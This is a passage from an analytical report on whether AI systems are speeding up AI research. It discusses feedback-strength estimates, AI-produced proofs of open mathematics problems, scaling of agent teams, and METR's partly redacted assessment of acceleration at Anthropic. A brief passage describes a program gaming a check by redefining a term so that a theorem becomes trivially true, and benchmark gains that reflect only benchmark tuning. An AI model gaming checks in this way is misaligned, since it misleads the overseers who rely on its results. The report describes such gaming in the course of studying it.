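A more promising way around the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how a method will perform in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size experiment would use. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if smarter systems kept getting better at predicting from small tests, the number of useful experiments could grow without more chips. Greater intelligence could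 then relieve the bottleneck in a way that adding researchers of the same ability could not. Chan and colleagues observe that researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, though such tests may become less informative as the largest models grow.

### How strong is the feedback now?

The returns ratio describes what would happen after full automation. To judge the present, one also needs to know how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort while people are still doing much of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three quantities to get the strength of the feedback:

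$$\text{returns ratio} \times \text{extra effort per ECI point} \times \text{ECI points from extra efficiency}$$

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power.

Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation uses a returns ratio of about 1. It also uses a gain of 6.5 points in a model's ECI score for each e-fold increase in efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. For the next doubling to take no longer than the last, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to increase it by about 15%.

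Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the experience of Anthropic's engineers. One of the company's 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is roughly 9% a point, and the strength of the feedback is

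$$1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5 \approx 0.56$$

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. It would need to be about 1.8 times as strong, and they think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

The futurist Ramez Naam gives a more pessimistic estimate in a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion. He says the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. He doubts a sudden explosion partly because OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the company's shortest internal research tasks (those that take a person less than 15 minutes) without human help.

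The most important input is how much AI now speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues' formula would give Naam's range if the gain over those 16 points were between 1.3 and 1.6 times instead of four. That is plausible, because technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such reports are only loosely connected to research progress, though, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still wait as long for an experiment.

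The result is also sensitive to how fast software efficiency has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, and the table shows what each implies if the other figures stay the same.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Returns ratio | Extra effort needed per ECI point | Strength of feedback at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small pretraining runs) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
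| 2.5-fold (largest pretraining runs) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training, 2025 estimate) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all of training, 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The feedback would already be above the threshold at tenfold growth. That estimate is probably too favourable, because research effort has also been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, the returns ratio would fall back to 1. The range in the table is too wide for the present data to show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

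Cunningham and colleagues are more confident about the direction. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the gain per point has probably been increasing. The figure for the latest models could therefore be higher than the 9% average since early 2025. Chan and colleagues likewise write that productivity gains are below the threshold but probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

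### Uneven progress and other frictions

Even if the feedback passed the threshold, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the development process than others, which could cause what they call growth spurts. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a developer's computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient and leaves the other unchanged, total use falls from 100 units to 50.5. The developer is less than twice as efficient overall, and further work on the improved process would achieve almost nothing. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses the chips at 50% of their maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast.

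*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, suggests where these limits may lie. AI agents can cheaply try many prompts, or many versions of the software around a model, and keep whatever works. Pretraining is harder to improve this way because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and money. The comparison is informal, but it implies that rapid gains from the easy improvements are weak evidence about what will happen once researchers have used up those improvements.

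A shortage of data could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of their answers. AI research may allow something similar, since a system can make a change, run a test and observe the result. Chan and colleagues expect this to be harder in fields such as biology, where tests are slower and more expensive.

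Training time is another constraint, since a large training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving the same model after its main training instead of starting again, but they say nobody knows how far this could go. Of the frictions they consider, they are most optimistic about diminishing returns, but their case there depends on the uncertain estimates of $r$. Eth and Davidson are co-authors of the paper, so its agreement with their earlier report is not surprising.

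Companies can also increase their supply of chips. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, and these can make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback could sustain an acceleration even if the software feedback alone were too weak. It is slower than the software feedback because companies have to raise money and build data centres. Local opposition, electricity shortages or the size of the economy could slow it further.

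### Experiments that could settle the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare how much progress they make. This would measure how well one can replace the other without relying on historical prices. Such an experiment is expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

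Doubling labour may be too small a change to be informative. With equal weights on labour and computing power, twice the labour raises effort by 46% if the elasticity of substitution between them, $\sigma$, is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, a difference a manager could hardly judge. Ten times the labour raises effort 4.3-fold if $\sigma$ is 2 but only 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. AI labour would make such large increases affordable.

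Researchers could decide between Whitfill and Wu's two versions by testing many proposed improvements in small models, then again at successively larger scales. If the small tests reliably predicted which improvements worked in large models, a shortage of frontier experiments would matter much less. Few organisations have enough computing power to run the largest tests.

The companies could fill other gaps with figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, because much of this research happens inside the companies before outsiders can see it.

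The least certain quantity in the feedback formula is how much extra research effort a more capable system provides. Cunningham and colleagues recommend measuring it with a randomised trial. A company could, for example, give similar teams AI systems five ECI points apart. At the threshold, the team with the better system would be more than twice as productive as the other team, compared with about 1.5 times as productive at the 9% rate. A trial of moderate size might detect that difference if it measured finished research rather than the amount of code.

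## Trials in which AI systems do research

A direct way to test whether smarter systems reach new results sooner is to give AI systems of different ability the same unsolved problems. Mathematics is the easiest field for such trials because computers can check the answers. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

### Sixty-eight open problems

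Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website listing 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), of which 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 conjectures from this list. Bloom chose only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help.

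A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while the other four models tested (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. That difference could be luck, but Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

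| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time in under 20 hours and for less than $300. Four less capable models solved neither with the same budget. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for Astra's advantage on these two problems.

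Spending more money helped much less than using a better model. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. Epoch AI's 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed. If the average chance of success had been 1.7% per attempt, all 172 would have failed only about one time in twenty, so the true chance was probably lower.

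The scores probably understate mathematical ability, because a system may find an argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written version cites.

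Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 previously unsolved problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

### What has been verified

That release was one of several large claims about AI and mathematics in 2026, some of which have been checked much more thoroughly than others.

| Date | Claim | Checks by early December 2026 |
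|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | Explicit counterexample, easy to check |
| 1 August | Ten results by GPT-6 Astra | Lean proofs |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | Lean proof, which does not match the written paper |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts from OpenAI | About half published without full verification |
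| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | Accepted by a committee that OpenAI convened |
| 20 November | Riemann Hypothesis | Certified in Lean by outside groups |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force | No outside check reported |

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said that Claude Fable 5 had helped him discover it. A reader can verify such a counterexample quickly by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give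 the same output, which is impossible for a reversible map.

Longer proofs are harder to check. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that Lean removes the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. For Navier–Stokes, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not match its written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the result is probably right even if the written argument has gaps.

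The October manuscripts are the least settled. They cover 372 groups of related results from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said that it had published about half of the results without full verification. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that in mid-November many of the results had still not been through the standard tests for AI-written Lean proofs.

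The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of about 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the Lean language and its library of mathematics, certified that the statement and proof were correct. Rubinstein ran his own checks and found no error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Five days after the announcement, Anthropic staff working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

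Few people doubt that this proof is correct, but nobody fully understands it yet. Rubinstein's working guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. If mathematicians have to understand a result before they can build on it, producing proofs faster will not speed up later discoveries by the same amount. AI systems may not have to wait for that understanding, since they can use a certified theorem as a step in another proof.

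### A faster rate or a cleared backlog?

So many results in half a year could reflect a backlog of problems that had become solvable but that no one had tried, rather than a lasting acceleration. Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems and people pose 50 new ones a year. If an AI system arrives that can solve a tenth of them, old and new, it solves 100 in the first month and after that only five a year. The first month's pace would greatly overstate the later pace.

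There is good evidence of a backlog. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* includes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of Astra's ten results in ordinary chats. Apparently nobody had asked them to try it before, although knowing that a problem is solvable also helps.

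Some of the harder results also completed work that people had begun. Scientific American traces the approach behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He expects the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, where no such groundwork exists, to take much longer.

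A backlog of neglected problems can't explain everything, though. Mathematicians had worked on most of Bloom's 68 problems for decades. He estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality before August 2026, yet 17 from his list fell in the following three months. (Epoch AI's count includes any solved without AI.)

The Riemann Hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so neglect cannot explain why it stayed unsolved for so long. Progress on it in 2026 also came in steps. In August, Anthropic announced a partial result by Claude and said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. OpenAI's October manuscripts included a claim that the zeta function has no zeros in a region where the hypothesis forbids them. Alpöge's proof followed in November. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous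 problem*, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

A discovery can also make others easier. Quanta Magazine describes a solution that applied a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully used on the problem. Within days, related techniques had been used to solve other important problems.

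The results fit a pattern in which each new model quickly solves the problems newly within its reach, and the rest wait for a better model. Over several models, discoveries could still come faster on average than before AI, but mostly in bursts. The time between bursts would depend on how quickly companies develop better models. The mathematical results are therefore evidence that greater capability brings discoveries sooner, but they do not form a self-improving loop, because a proof about prime numbers does little to speed up development of the next model.

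Nobody outside the companies can calculate the success rate precisely, because the companies rarely publish their failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI tried other major problems without success before its August announcement but has not disclosed how many. The October figures allow a rough estimate. If each of the 372 groups answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9% of them. It may have solved more, because International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published only results it considered significant.

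### More agents or better ones?

The Navier–Stokes result suggests that large numbers of AI researchers can achieve what a few cannot. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a flow. Roughly 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes itself in 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages.

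However, the number of agents was not the only difference. OpenAI's staff moved agents over from other problems, gave them the solution of the easier problem, passed the best ideas between groups and switched to a better version of the model part-way through. They had begun the effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Nobody ran the same model on Navier–Stokes with 100 agents, so how much the other 9,900 contributed is unknown.

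In an October 2026 sequel to his post on self-improvement, Naam reviews experiments that did vary the number of agents. He finds that adding agents gets many problems solved faster, but increases the ability to solve harder problems very slowly. In the clearest evidence from larger teams, the gains were logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same gain, so going from 50 agents to 100 helps as much as going from 500,000 to a million. In some experiments the gains may have stopped.

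Models of an intelligence explosion are built on far larger gains. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, for example, each doubling of researchers brings a 2.6-fold gain. Naam argues that if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain an explosion.

He is right about the long run, but the returns could still support a long burst of progress. Suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of agents but takes 10% more work than the last, and each doubling of agents adds a fifth of the original research rate. The time between doublings then shrinks by about 20% over the first five doublings. It later lengthens, returning to its original length after about 14 doublings, when efficiency has risen 16,000-fold. If the first doubling took a month, all 14 would take about a year.

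Naam's figures also concern how well a team does on a set of hard problems, and such scores level off once the team has solved every problem within its reach. Ten independent attempts will almost certainly solve a problem that a system solves one time in three, but even a thousand may not solve a problem that is beyond the system. But a company could give every agent a different problem. The number of results would then grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, as long as there were enough suitable problems and computing power.

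Whether extra agents would speed up AI research therefore depends on what AI research needs. If progress comes from thousands of separate small improvements, a large workforce could find many of them at once. Naam expects that self-improvement will need conceptual breakthroughs to sustain itself, and he sees little sign that more copies of today's models would produce them. His comparison extends from experiments with around a hundred agents to a hypothetical billion, a factor of ten million, so it doesn't deserve much weight. He also says that he has less data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

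The Erdős problems give some support to his view that quality matters more than number. Dozens of repeated attempts with Astra brought only three solutions beyond the original two, while the unreleased model behind the October manuscripts solved many more. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland warns in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI's model also did not work under Epoch AI's rules, so the comparison is imperfect.

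### Research without a set problem

In all these trials, the AI systems worked on problems that somebody else had stated. Most research also involves deciding what question to ask, what evidence would answer it and whether the result is interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark tests only problem-solving. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the smaller results that make up a large proof) is often much harder than proving them.

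Kirgis and colleagues tried a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model credits. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

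A comparable trial in mathematics went much better. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published. Four AI systems attempted them, and thirty experts judged the answers. At least one answer passed for seven of the ten problems. As in the AI research trial, the questions were unpublished and people did the grading, so automatic checking of the final answer can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the mathematical problems specified exactly what a solution had to show, while in AI research the researcher has to decide much of that.

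Two papers are a small sample. Agents that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row in a quarter of such trials. Newer models might also do better. But the failures suggest that competent engineering is not enough to produce an acceptable paper.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which the company reported on in August 2026, worked on a different kind of task, with a well-defined target that made it much easier to correct mistakes along the way. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.) Suppose a project requires ten decisions, and a researcher gets each one right 80% of the time. Without feedback, she gets all ten right in only 11% of projects. If a test exposes each mistake at once, she can retry each decision until she gets it right, and the project needs only about 25% more attempts, which a fast AI system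 can easily make.

A well-defined target is useful only if reaching it requires the intended work. Even in mathematics, a program might redefine a term so that a hard theorem becomes trivially true. Epoch AI guards against this by comparing every definition with a trusted copy. Few measures in AI research are as hard to cheat. A change that raises a benchmark score may have made the model more capable, or only better at that benchmark.

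### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel argues that greater intelligence does shorten the time between discoveries, which would make the progress of 2026 a sign of what is about to happen in AI research. An article in Understanding AI says that proving the Riemann Hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work needed to make AI models more capable, but it also says that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

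The comparison with proofs works well for the part of AI research that aims to improve software efficiency, where AI systems have a clear target and a number to improve. Better models have found proofs sooner, so one might expect them to find efficiency improvements sooner too.

However, checking an improvement to an AI system can take far longer than checking a proof. Outside groups certified 17 million lines of Lean in a day, whereas testing a new training method at full scale can take months. Even if AI systems came up with ideas as quickly in AI research as in mathematics, these tests could still limit how fast the research advances.

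The mathematical record also provides little evidence of how well AI systems choose research directions. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. If AI research works in the same way, AI systems could make it much faster and still depend on people to decide what to work on. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' trial had to make more of those decisions themselves, and neither of their papers was good enough.

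## Measurements of progress inside AI companies

AI companies have the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. They know how capable each new model is, when it was ready and how much computing power they used to train it. Outsiders rarely see these records, but in 2026 Anthropic let the evaluation organisation METR examine many of them. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

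METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

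### How METR arrived at a doubling

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates that since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A gain that used to take twelve months would now take a little over six, or about four to eight months across the interval.

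The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well. At 1.1, progress would hardly have accelerated, since the twelve-month gain would still take eleven months.

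When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks. Progress on these tests has probably sped up, but "twice as fast" is a rough figure.

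### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute contributes to progress but can't explain why progress sped up. METR's finding makes it less likely that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored far above the earlier trend because Anthropic trained it with an unusual amount of compute. Forecasting AI Futures suggested that, if this popular explanation were right, the gain might be temporary.

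METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, that would mean other causes multiplied its pace by about 1.2 and AI multiplied it by a further 1.7. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI.

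The first researcher's account illustrates how AI can shorten the time between discoveries without having better ideas than people. If a team tests five times as many ideas of the same quality, it will find good ones sooner. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. So even if AI caused most of the doubling, much of the effect may have come from abundant labour rather than greater intelligence.

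Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster AI made their own work. The average answer for the best internal model in October was about 12 times faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed differs from the company's. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who works twelve times as fast still has to wait for her experiments.

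Similar doubts apply to earlier figures. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in an Anthropic risk report for its small sample and its framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic staff had also reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, which Redwood thinks very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

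### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered but could not describe the redacted evidence.

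The redactions make the 80% estimate harder to assess than the AECI analysis. Enough of the AECI analysis is public for outsiders to have debated it, but readers can't see some of the evidence METR used in the 80% estimate to weigh AI against other causes. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

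The same problem affects METR's conclusion about bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. If true, this would partly answer the worry that extra researchers are little use without more computing power for experiments. But METR is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis supporting the conclusion.

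Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Anthropic's agreement does not independently confirm METR's conclusions, but METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

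### Other explanations

Anthropic may have made a single large jump and then returned to its old pace. thezvi accepts that the released models alone could show a step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate. METR addressed this possibility by including newer, unreleased models. After a one-off jump, these models should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. According to Brinsa, including them made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible.

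Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If the company's normal rate were a third higher than its measured rate before October 2025, the 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.4-fold. The published findings don't establish why progress would have been slow.

METR also acknowledges that the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's tests of publicly available models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems,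 and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results weaken the link between AECI scores and self-improvement. A model can become much better at writing and running experiments without becoming much better at deciding which experiments are worth running. However, METR saw evidence that AECI growth had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so AECI growth could either overstate or understate progress.

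Another explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. After METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, compared different companies' public ECI scores. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and each company appears to have sped up only once.

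Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. This leads nostalgebraist to ask why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later.

METR's finding about training compute does not by itself rule this out, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025 also fits this explanation. But METR had detailed data on reinforcement learning at Anthropic and still attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, though the public can't tell how strong its reasons were.

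If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the acceleration should fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in 2026, predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training compute and grows twentyfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. It can't grow at that pace for a third year, because it would then need 125% of the total. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. An acceleration caused by AI assistance has no such built-in limit, so the next year or two of data should help distinguish the two explanations.

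### Why other measures look different

The public ECI shows no doubling in the pace of progress in 2026. In Epoch AI's figures, the best available score rose fairly steadily from September 2024 to September 2026, by about 14 points a year. But this series follows whichever company is ahead, so one company can speed up a lot without changing it much.

Suppose the leading company is at 150 points and gains 14 a year, while a competitor at 148 has doubled its pace from 8 points a year to 16. For the first year, the industry's best score still rises by 14 points. After the competitor catches up, the best score rises by 16 points a year, a change that would be hard to see in a handful of noisy scores. The public series also leaves out unreleased models, and including them raised METR's estimate for Anthropic.

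Anthropic's index of research automation, published in September 2026, shows a much steeper rise. The company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of its AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. These estimates call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures who leads the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude led 26% of the work but took as long over it as people would, research would be no faster. If it finished that 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If AI assistance also halved the time people needed for the rest, research would be 2.7 times as fast. A more than twenty-five-fold rise in the share of work Claude leads is therefore compatible with a doubled rate of progress, or with AI causing none of the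 acceleration.

Anthropic's public estimates of its acceleration were lower than METR's. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The company also lowered its confidence in that assessment, because models had begun to score too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to register further improvement. In the private version, Anthropic allowed that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

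KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

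Anthropic later published more specific figures for the acceleration, giving 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 may reflect chance in the early estimates rather than a growing acceleration. Each figure estimates the average rate since the change, using slightly more data than the one before, so if the true rate had been constant at 1.9, early estimates could have been too low by chance and then risen towards it. The indicator in the private August report had also already implied 1.97, before any of these three estimates.

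### One acceleration or a continuing one?

If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, the company needs half as long to make a given gain. If the rate then stays constant, that time stops falling, whereas a fast takeoff of the kind Good and Yudkowsky described requires it to keep falling.

Suppose each gain of a certain size used to take 12 months, and the first gain after some change takes six. The table shows three ways progress could continue. It could return to its old pace, stay twice as fast, or keep speeding up, with each gain taking 20% less time than the one before.

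| | Temporary burst | Lasting doubling | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gain (months) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
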